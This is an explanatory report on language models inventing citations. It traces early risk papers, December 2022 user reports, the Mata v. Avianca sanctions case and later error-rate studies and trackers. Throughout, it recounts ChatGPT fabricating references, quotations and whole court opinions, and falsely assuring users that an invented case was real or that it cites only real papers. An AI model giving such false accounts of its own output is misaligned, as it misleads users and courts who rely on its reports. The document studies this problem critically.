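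System cards have become more precise about how often models are wrong. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 hallucinated on a third of the questions in a test about public figures, twice the rate of the older o1, and o4-mini on 48%, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling*. The rate for o3 was higher partly because it made more claims overall, both true and false, though Techzine reported that OpenAI did not know the underlying cause. Later that year, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less. Error rates on questions about people do not measure how often a model will invent court cases.

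The rules on legal use have also become more detailed. OpenAI's terms now prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Tom's Guide covered the change in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* said that by stating that it does not give legal advice, OpenAI makes it harder for users to sue it for malpractice. These terms would not have stopped the lawyers in *Mata*, who were licensed professionals.

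The system card's argument about trust has remained relevant longer than most of the early warnings. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) repeats it for models that hallucinate less than GPT-4 did, and gives "plausible citations" as an example of what people miss once they stop checking.

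## Risk papers that foresaw the harm, and what users reported in December 2022

While developers were publishing general warnings, other researchers tried to predict how false text from language models would harm people. Five publications between March 2021 and March 2022 described parts of what later went wrong in court. In December 2022, ChatGPT's first users began reporting that it invented sources.

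### Why readers trust fluent text

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, explained why people believe machine-written text. Readers imagine a writer who meant something by the words, even when they know nothing about that writer. They do the same with a language model's output, although nobody meant anything by it. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to their probabilities in its training text, without reference to meaning.

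Bender and colleagues argued that harm follows because readers also assume that someone is responsible for the truth of what they read. Although they did not apply this argument to citations, it fits them well, because a complete reference suggests that someone has consulted the source.

The paper relied mostly on linguistic research into how people understand each other, and on one arrest. Israeli police detained a Palestinian man after translation software rendered "good morning" in his Arabic Facebook post as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The case shows that a fluent error can do serious damage when the reader can't check the original. But it involved a two-word greeting and a translation program, and most of the paper's other examples of harm concern prejudice and abuse rather than invented facts.

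The paper also reprints a GPT-3 answer, full of dates, ranks and postings, about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. Bender and colleagues used it to show how coherent the output had become and did not discuss whether the details were right.

### False legal advice and false statements in briefs

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, addressed legal harm more directly. Across six areas, it described 21 risks, including harm from false information "in medicine or law" (DeepMind, 2021). For example, somebody might ask which drugs or weapons they may own, get a wrong answer and unintentionally commit a crime. The victim in this example is a member of the public, who is less likely to spot the error than a lawyer with a case database.

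Weidinger and colleagues argued that such errors were to be expected because a likely sentence need not be true. Even a model trained only on true sentences, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Invented references often mix real details in the same way. The team concluded that neither cleaner training text nor larger models would fully solve the problem.

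Weidinger and colleagues also anticipated, by fifteen months, the argument about trust that OpenAI made in its GPT-4 system card. They wrote that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more heavily. With numbers this extreme, the better model makes one fiftieth as many errors, so more of its errors would get through only if users checked over 98% of the worse model's answers. That could happen if people gave up on the worse model. Weidinger and colleagues were in any case concerned with how serious the consequences would be, and a rare error can be very harmful if nobody expects it.

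The paper labelled the risk "observed" and called it well documented, but it cited no legal incident. Its example came from medicine, where practitioners had asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot had answered "I think you should".

The paper includes a fabricated reference in an imaginary dialogue. A user asks what to do about constant fights with his wife, and the model's reply cites "recent research (VanDjik, 2021)" as showing that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases. Weidinger and colleagues labelled this "fabricated information that may lead users to cause harm". So a year before ChatGPT came out, researchers at a major laboratory had imagined a model backing up a falsehood with an invented study. However, they used the dialogue to illustrate incitement to unethical acts, and did not mention the citation when discussing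 that risk. The paper also lists 21 risks, so it is less surprising that one resembles what happened later.

The most specific forecast about lawyers came from Stanford. Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), surveyed large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and their chapter on law uses the automatic writing of a court brief as its main example. A program would need to do several things that models of the time could not do reliably:

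- read very long documents and write long arguments, since a brief to the US Supreme Court can run to 15,000 words
- retrieve the relevant decisions and know which ones later courts had overruled
- apply a legal rule to new facts
- avoid creating "fake facts", a problem that two earlier studies had found in existing models

On the last point, they warned that in law "false statements can lead to sanctions against attorneys". A judge sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* 22 months later.

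Bommasani and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the third requirement by asking about liquidated damages, a sum that a contract fixes in advance for a breach. American courts generally refuse to enforce the sum if it is so high that it amounts to a punishment. GPT-3 stated this rule correctly. The researchers then asked about a contract under which the seller of a Toyota Corolla owed a million dollars for late delivery, and GPT-3 answered that the buyer was entitled to the full amount. It gave the same answer when they repeated the rule in the question and called the sum exorbitant. This single exchange illustrates a weakness in reasoning but does not measure it, and it did not test whether GPT-3 invented sources.

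In the chapter, Bommasani and colleagues discuss citations but do not warn that a model might make up a court decision. They mention research on models that recommend relevant citations to lawyers, which they count as a benefit, and note that the unusual structure of legal citations can confuse text-processing software. The phrase "fake facts" could cover an invented decision, but a lawyer might equally take it to mean a false account of a client's accident. Their judgment that writing briefs was probably beyond the models of 2021 could still have discouraged readers from using them for that purpose.

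### Search engines that write their own answers

Search engine researchers wrote more directly about citations. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model could one day replace a search engine's index. The four worked at Google but stressed that the paper was not a product plan.

"Rethinking Search: Making Domain Experts out of Dilettantes" described existing models as dilettantes, which seem to know a lot but have only shallow knowledge. In training, a model learns which words go together but not which document a statement came from. It may therefore write that red wine has certain health benefits without being able to point to the study behind the claim. This is why asking a model for its sources is a different task from asking it for facts.

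They proposed to fix this by training a single model on words and document identifiers together, so that it could name its sources as it wrote. They also considered adding citations afterwards with a separate procedure, but feared that the sources might not match the text. Meta's team tried something close to the first idea with Galactica, using titles as identifiers, and found that the model invented some of the titles.

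Metzler and colleagues described hallucination as common to all modern language models and wrote that it would have to be addressed before people could trust the output as they trust an expert. They did not describe any particular victim. Their paper is a proposal and contains no experiment on how often a model would cite the wrong document or a nonexistent one.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, replied that the whole idea was mistaken because language models manipulate the form of language and have no underlying set of facts to express. They argued that inventing things is a result of how the models work rather than a fault that engineers can remove later. In one of their scenarios, a tenant asks who can help prevent an eviction. The model blends text from charities, government offices and predatory companies, then attaches a link to one or more of them. They wrote that nothing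 in the design "ensures a solid, reliable link between the synthesized text and the cited resource".

In another scenario, which is even closer to a fabricated reference, someone in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The model writes digits in the format of a phone number, which may not appear in any source, and perhaps links to an unrelated page about nurses. A case citation also has a fixed format that a model can fill with invented numbers.

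Shah and Bender expected users to believe such answers because a direct answer sounds final, while a list of results encourages further reading. Their one real example was from 2021, when Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. It should have challenged the question. The rest of their case is argument and imagined searches, with no measurements.

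Their objection was partly too pessimistic, since systems that fetch real pages before answering invent far fewer sources. But these systems still cite real sources that don't support the text, which is the problem in the eviction scenario.

The debate reached some people outside the field when MIT Technology Review (2022) covered it on 29 March. The article quoted Bender's view that the vision itself was wrong, because it is "infantilizing" to suggest that people get information by having an expert hand it to them. Her argument was about how people should learn, and a lawyer who needed an answer quickly could easily have disagreed with it.

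None of the five groups mentioned invented case law in what they wrote about false text. Together they described professional sanctions, false legal information, a made-up study and unreliable citations, but a reader would have had to combine these warnings from separate papers. They also wrote before the public could try a free chatbot, so few people outside research had reason to look for their predictions.

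### Invented sources in ChatGPT's first month

In December 2022, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked ChatGPT about a phenomenon she had made up, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon". The answer was so specific that she checked whether the phenomenon existed after all. Its citations credited well-known physicists with papers they had never written. NPR included her account in a story that WHYY republished as *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*.

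OpenAI's launch post had said that ChatGPT could challenge incorrect premises, but in Kubacka's test it supplied evidence for one. The test does not show how ChatGPT responds to questions with true premises, because there was no correct reference for it to give.

A user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported that ChatGPT had made up five references. The AI Incident Database preserves the post in *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022). The user wanted references on the mathematical properties of lists, had found little through Google, and was delighted when ChatGPT returned five titles with authors and links. The first was "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists", credited to Peter J. Cameron, with a Cambridge University Press web address. Some of the named authors had publication pages, but the titles were not on them.

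The last link did open a real paper, on "Grain mixes for subgrade layers". The site finds a paper by the number in the address and ignores the title beside it, so an invented number can lead to somebody else's work. A user who checked only that the link opened would have taken the reference to be real.

Five fabricated references out of five is weak evidence of the average fabrication rate. At the 55% rate that Walters and Wilder later measured for GPT-3.5, five independent references would all be fabricated about one time in twenty. Errors on an obscure topic tend to occur together, which makes an entirely false list more likely. People are also more inclined to post such a list than one with a single false entry.

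The database's entry, *ChatGPT Provided Non-Existent Citations and Links when Prompted by Users*, dates the incident to 30 November 2022. That is the day ChatGPT was released, so the date does not prove that anyone had noticed the problem by then. One of the four reports filed under the entry is OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which is older than ChatGPT.

The NPR story is better evidence of what the general public could have known. It explained that scientists call such inventions "hallucinations", described the false citations ChatGPT had given Kubacka, and mentioned that Meta had withdrawn Galactica. It also quoted Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that ChatGPT often gives an impressive answer that is "just dead wrong". A listener needed no technical knowledge to understand this. But the headline was about homework, and the story opened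 with students cheating, so a lawyer might reasonably have skipped it.

### The study that ChatGPT invented and then withdrew

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who had studied how media coverage affects citations, got an invented source without asking for one. He describes the exchange in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (2023), published on 13 January on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog for academic publishers. ChatGPT accurately answered his first question, whether childhood vaccines cause autism. He then asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT answered that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found that tweeted articles received 9% more citations.

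Davis knew the research and had never heard of this study. He searched for about 20 minutes and then wrote to an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who had not heard of it either. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it apologized and said it could not find any such study. He asked how the mistake had happened, and it attributed the mistake to training data that ended in 2021. Davis found this unconvincing, because outdated information does not explain a study that never existed.

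In most later tests, people asked for references, but he asked an ordinary factual question, and ChatGPT cited the false study to support its answer. Someone who never asks ChatGPT for sources could still be given a false one.

The apology could also mislead, because it suggests that a user can expose an invented source by asking about it. In a comment under the post on 14 January, Richard Gedye wondered whether requiring ChatGPT to include references might have prevented the problem. Natan Slifkin replied that ChatGPT had cited several papers to him that did not exist, and when he asked whether it had made them up, it answered that it only ever cited real ones. Davis had challenged it in much the same way and got the opposite answer. As Kubacka pointed out in another comment, ChatGPT has no notion of truth and is not connected to a store of facts, so neither an apology nor a denial is the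 result of a check.

Another commenter, Ruth Smalley, reported that her husband had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a book on a reading list. They could not find the quotation in the book, and ChatGPT then answered that it had no access to books. ChatGPT therefore invented quotations as well as references, which matters in law because briefs quote decisions at length.

Several readers were surprised, although ChatGPT had been public for six weeks. One had expected hedging but not "outright fabrication". Another, who managed the stacks of a university library in Texas, wrote that he had thought this impossible and would now warn students. If these readers, who worked with references every day and read a blog about scholarly publishing, didn't know that ChatGPT could fabricate references, most lawyers probably didn't either.

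### What reached lawyers before March 2023

Lawyers also got a warning before the end of 2022. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *ChatGPT Chatbot Can Write Anything from Student Essays to Legal Briefs* (2022), a law blog post of 28 December, said that ChatGPT cannot check whether what it writes is true. It quoted Min Chen, a vice president at the legal research company LexisNexis, which had been experimenting with the program. Chen thought ChatGPT was "not reliable enough as a decision-making tool for serious legal research", because it sometimes gave long answers that seemed to make sense but got the facts wrong.

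LexisNexis, a company that lawyers know well, gave this sound advice nine weeks before the brief in *Mata*. But it sells a competing service, so a sceptical reader might have discounted the advice. The post was also enthusiastic about ChatGPT, which had left its writer "absolutely blown away". Chen mentioned only wrong facts, not invented court decisions.

Clear early reports of invented court cases are harder to find. A lawyer at the firm Morris, Manning & Martin tried ChatGPT for legal work and found that it contradicted itself and "fabricated citations to support its responses". The New Zealand Law Society warned that the cases ChatGPT cites may be fake, after lawyers had asked its libraries for decisions that did not exist. Its example was a question about the leading case on economic disparity under New Zealand's law on dividing a couple's property. The *Mata* lawyers needed warnings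 like these, but it is uncertain whether either was published before 1 March 2023. Others may well have reported invented cases earlier, in tweets or messages between colleagues that are now hard to trace.

Warnings from librarians outside the legal field can be dated more firmly. Macquarie University in Sydney published a post in February 2023 on why ChatGPT generates fake references, and Duke University's library followed on 9 March. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant* (Hicks, 2023) links to both. The two Duke librarians advised readers not to ask ChatGPT for sources at all, but to ask it which databases to search. This advice is better than a notice about occasional errors because readers can act on it, but it appeared eight days after the lawyers filed their brief.

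Hicks also describes how hard it was to recognise the references as fake. A researcher at the University of Southern California asked for 35 sources, including "Loan-out corporations for entertainers and athletes", supposedly from the *Journal of Legal Tax Research*. Amy Chatfield, a medical librarian, and a colleague could not find any of them. Chatfield noticed that every title included the term "loan-out corporation", and that many were dated 2018 or 2019, too soon after the tax law that had made the term popular. She said the references had fooled her "for a good 10 minutes". A lawyer checking a single citation would not have had a list in which to notice such patterns.

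In May 2023, when the judge in *Mata* demanded an explanation, the legal news site Above the Law (2023) called the brief another of ChatGPT's "well-documented court case hallucinations". That description was fair by then, but it is weak evidence of what was known in February. Duke's law library also published a guide in May to checking whether a citation is real (Duke Law, 2023). The guide pointed readers to Google Scholar and Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, two free collections of court decisions that predate ChatGPT.

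A lawyer who followed AI news closely could have known by the end of 2022 that ChatGPT invented academic references, and could have guessed that it would do the same with cases. The early reports came from people checking subjects they knew well, and were consistent across physics, mathematics and publishing. But none included a rate of fabrication, and most appeared where programmers, publishers or librarians would see them. A lawyer who relied on legal news alone would more likely have read that ChatGPT was impressive and sometimes wrong.

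## The Mata brief compared with what was already known

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, an air-travel treaty with a two-year limit for filing suit. Mata's lawyers needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) described their search in enough detail to compare each step with the earlier evidence.

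### From the first prompt to the filing

Steven Schwartz did the research. He practised in New York's state courts and could not appear in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, and its subscription to a smaller service, Fastcase, gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT, but he had heard about it from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

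Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The chatbot answered in general terms and cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

Schwartz had only the excerpts that ChatGPT gave him, and he quoted from them in the brief. LoDuca checked the brief for style, read none of the cases and filed it on 1 March.

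Schwartz testified that he had found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase and had looked for the full text of *Varghese* without success. Castel could not establish whether that search came before the filing or only before the lawyers' next submission in April. Finding two real cases may have made the missing one seem less suspicious. Schwartz told the court he had assumed *Varghese* was unpublished or hard to get, because he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

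Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven of the missing ones. The few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court also searched, with no more success, and in April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions.

### The opinions filed on 25 April

The lawyers did not withdraw the brief. On 25 April they filed what they presented as copies or excerpts of eight decisions, and said they could not find the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. ChatGPT had written six of the eight, including the judges' names and docket numbers.

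Seven of the nine decisions therefore did not exist as cited. The judge presumably asked for the cases he doubted, so this proportion is not a fabrication rate. It is also not surprising, because at the 55% rate that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5's academic references, seven or more out of nine independent references would be fabricated about 15% of the time.

The invented opinions looked real but contained errors a reader could notice. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns into the case of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Another opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as a precedent.

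*Varghese* also contains all three kinds of citation error. One case it cites, *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, does not exist. Two others, *Zicherman* and the bankruptcy decision *In re BDC 56*, are real but have the wrong citations. ChatGPT kept the volume number of each and changed the series, so that *Zicherman* moved from volume 516 of the *U.S. Reports* to volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. The model had probably learned part of each citation. Six more decisions are real and correctly cited, but they do not contain the quoted words or support the point. One of them, which *Varghese* cites on bankruptcy, is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

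### Why the judge imposed a penalty

On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT, but wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research. At the hearing he conceded that ChatGPT had been his research.

His account of when he questioned ChatGPT also changed. In May he submitted screenshots in which he asked whether *Varghese* was real and ChatGPT's output said it was. He presented them as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, which implied that he had asked before filing. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was false. If the June account is true, the best-known exchange in the affair did not influence either filing.

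On 22 June Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel did not penalise the lawyers for using AI, and wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Because he had raised the matter himself, he could penalise them only if he found that they had acted in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. A lawyer who realises that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it can meet that standard.

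The finding against Schwartz concerned the April filing. By then he knew that Avianca's lawyers and the court could not find the cases, and he had failed to find *Varghese* himself. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of that filing without any basis, and had obtained extra time by claiming to be on holiday when Schwartz was the one away. Judge Castel also held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without reading a single case. The penalty was therefore for the March brief as well as the cover-up, although Castel wrote that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

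### Each step beside the earlier evidence

The table compares each step with what others had already shown in examples, measured or warned about. It includes evidence from early 2023 that predates the filing.

| Step | Earlier evidence | Model or users? |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz asks for cases supporting his argument | Shown: InstructGPT and ChatGPT sometimes accepted false premises | Both |
| ChatGPT invents the citations | Measured for scientific papers in Galactica; shown for ChatGPT in December 2022 | Model |
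| LoDuca files without reading the cases | Measured: most physicists citing one famous paper copied the reference; warned: notice on ChatGPT's screen | Users |
| Avianca's lawyers cannot find the cases | Shown: readers had exposed invented papers by looking them up | Users |
| ChatGPT writes whole opinions | Shown for scientific text, but apparently not for court opinions | Model |
| ChatGPT vouches for *Varghese* | Shown in January 2023 for academic papers; no rate | Model |
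| The lawyers defend the cases and change their account | None | Users |
| The judge imposes a penalty | Warned: Stanford researchers wrote in 2021 that false statements in briefs could bring sanctions | Users |

There is a strong case that the Mata brief revealed nothing new about the flaw. Researchers understood how a model produces a reference, Meta had measured how often one invented titles for rarely cited papers, and newspapers and radio had reported public examples. Schwartz wanted decisions on a narrow point, where invention was most likely. Applying Meta's results to court cases was a guess, since its team had left law journals out of Galactica's training text, but it was a safe guess because the process of predicting one word after another is the same for every subject.

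Nobody seems to have published an error rate for court cases before the brief. The best evidence for this is that Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, describe their evidence as the first systematic evidence of the problem and say it had received only anecdotal treatment until then. *Mata* could not supply a rate either, because it was a single brief.

The full opinions are a better candidate for something new. Earlier testers had mostly asked for references and then looked them up elsewhere. When a user instead asks the same model for the text of an invented case, it can produce a document that seems to confirm the citation. This was a new and more dangerous example of fabrication, but it differed from the earlier ones mainly in length. Galactica had already written articles, and Meta's OPT had described research that nobody had done. ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese*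 also had a precedent, since Natan Slifkin had described a similar answer in a blog comment six weeks before the filing.

The lawyers' conduct is the most informative part of the case, though it is evidence about users and adds nothing to what was known about the model. Researchers knew that people cite works they haven't read, but had not shown that two experienced lawyers would stand by invented sources after an opponent and a judge had failed to find them. The situation was new for a court, and Castel had called it "an unprecedented circumstance".

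The setting also explains why the flaw became famous through a court case rather than a journal. Peer reviewers seldom look up references, but opposing lawyers have a strong reason to, and Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases in two weeks.

### Error rates for questions about real cases

Dahl and colleagues measured how well models knew American case law. They drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of federal court and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. There were 14 kinds of question, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion and what the central holding was. For nine of these, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records:

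error rate = number of wrong answers ÷ number of questions.

A model that declined to answer did not count as wrong. Across these questions, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. GPT-4 did little better than chance at stating whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision.

The other five questions had no ready answer key, so the researchers asked each one twice, with some randomness, and counted contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the count gives a minimum error rate. GPT-4 gave contradictory answers about the central holding for 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases. There were only 100 cases at each level, and the method could not detect a mistake that a model repeated.

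The headline range of 58% to 88% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because it comes from prompts with three worked examples, which discouraged models from declining. When the researchers asked for a quotation from an appeals court decision without examples, GPT-3.5 almost never gave a false one, mainly because it declined. With the examples, it gave a false quotation every time.

More importantly, this is not a fabrication rate. All the cases in the main tests were real, and a model that names the wrong author of a real opinion has not invented a case. In the test closest to measuring fabrication, the model had to name any precedent cited in a given decision. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 was wrong between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the court, but a wrong answer could still be a real case that the decision did not cite. Nobody in the study asked for decisions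 on a point of law, as Schwartz did, and counted how many did not exist.

The pattern of errors resembled Galactica's. Models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth, ranked by their place in the citation network. Dahl and colleagues could not count mentions in the training text as Meta had, but the result suggests that models struggle with rarely mentioned court decisions as they do with rarely cited papers.

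In a test in the appendix that bears directly on *Mata*, the researchers made up cases with plausible names and citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, and asked the models whether they were real. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases, 80% of the appeals court cases and 97% of the district court cases. It also answered correctly for nearly all the real cases, but only because it answered "yes" to almost everything.

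Suppose that half of the appeals court cases a user asks about are invented. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to 99.7% of the real cases and 79.9% of the invented ones, so after a "yes" the chance that the case is real is

0.997 / (0.997 + 0.799) ≈ 0.56.

The "yes" answer raises the chance that the case is real from 50% to only 56%. For GPT-4, which answered "yes" to 76.3% of the real cases and 3.4% of the invented ones, the same calculation gives 96%. Dahl and colleagues dismiss GPT-4's result as a bias towards denying that any case exists, but this seems too harsh, since it answered "yes" to about three quarters of the real ones.

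The test used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, which may differ from the one Schwartz used. Still, it measured how often the model gave false assurances, which could not be learned from *Mata* alone or from a few anecdotes.

### Tests of legal research tools

After *Mata*, legal publishers promoted tools that fetch real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well. People with legal training graded every answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

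Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered about 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates were roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake.

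Most of the errors the researchers describe involve real sources. In four of their ten Westlaw examples, the tool stated the opposite of what the court had held. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis could still call that citation hallucination-free because it linked to a real decision. The tools still occasionally invented material, as when Westlaw's described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

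These rates can't be compared with the 55% for GPT-3.5's academic references, because they cover many more kinds of error. The questions were also meant to be demanding, and LexisNexis had released a new version by the time the study came out. OpenAI and DeepMind had suspected before ChatGPT that looking up sources replaces many invented citations with real ones that don't support the claim, and the results do support this.

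Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot, although Avianca's lawyers caught both kinds in *Mata*.

### How many cases have followed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count of court decisions involving material that AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though recent decisions may take time to reach him. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

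In Britain the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and 100 eight weeks later, as he reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). He had known of only two or three cases in February 2025, and had expected the technology to improve so much that the problem would no longer be significant by now.

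The growth of Lee's list is consistent with Charlotin's falling numbers, because Lee's total is cumulative and includes suspected and disputed entries. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed or otherwise problematic use of AI. Some did not involve citations. In one, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement.

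Incident trackers can also blame AI for mistakes it may not have made. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section containing them but could not explain where the cases came from, and the court did not settle the question. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that one incident tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. People cited nonexistent works long before language models existed, so her denial could be true.

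Invented cases can spread once they are in print. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm included three of the fake cases in their brief's list of authorities before correcting it. One British tribunal decision, which Lee quotes, leaves out the names of the suspect cases so that language models will not learn and cite them again.

### Does ignorance explain the repetition?

Schwartz's explanation was that he did not know ChatGPT could invent a case. For the filing of 1 March this is believable, and Castel did not find that he knew the cases were false that day. He rejected Schwartz's claim to have remained unaware until May. If ignorance were the main cause, worldwide publicity about *Mata* should have made such filings rarer. Thousands followed, but their number alone does not refute the explanation, because it depends on at least four things:

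known cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented source × share that nobody checks × share that courts detect and report.

Users could have learned a great deal from *Mata* even though the number of known cases went up. Suppose ten times as many people use AI for filings, courts become twice as good at catching mistakes, models invent sources half as often, and users skip checking sources half as often. The number of known cases still rises fivefold, since 10 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 5.

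Use has certainly grown. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. The 2026 decline is equally hard to interpret, because better models would reduce the count even if nobody checked more often.

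Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. In Britain they account for 64% of the entries on Lee's list, while lawyers and law-firm teams account for 18%. Someone fighting an employer without a lawyer may never have heard of *Mata*, so ignorance remains a good explanation for many of these cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those caught were most often using chatbots. Legal research tools may invent fewer cases, but chatbots are cheaper and far more widely available.

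Some people may rely on a language model without realising it. Even a lawyer who would never ask a chatbot for cases can copy a case from an AI answer at the top of a results page. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search.

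Other incidents are hard to blame on ignorance. In August 2026 a British tribunal struck a foreign lawyer named Kumar off the register after he cited nonexistent cases in his filings. According to Lee, he had used AI again after the first errors came to light. He also had an unrelated criminal conviction, but the tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a more striking American case, in which a lawyer's filing contained quotations that did not exist in the decisions he cited. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct the inaccurate account of the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

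Two examples cannot show how common this is. The databases contain only failures, so they leave out everyone who learned about the flaw and checked their citations. But the two cases do show that knowing about the flaw is not always enough. The lawyer still has to open and read each decision, which uses up some of the time that AI saved.

Researchers have the same problem, and many of them know a lot about language models. Zhao and colleagues conservatively estimate that scientific papers from 2025 contain 146,932 nonexistent references produced by language models. These references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, where researchers are most likely to know about the flaw. They were also more common in papers by small teams and early-career authors, who may have fewer colleagues to check their work.
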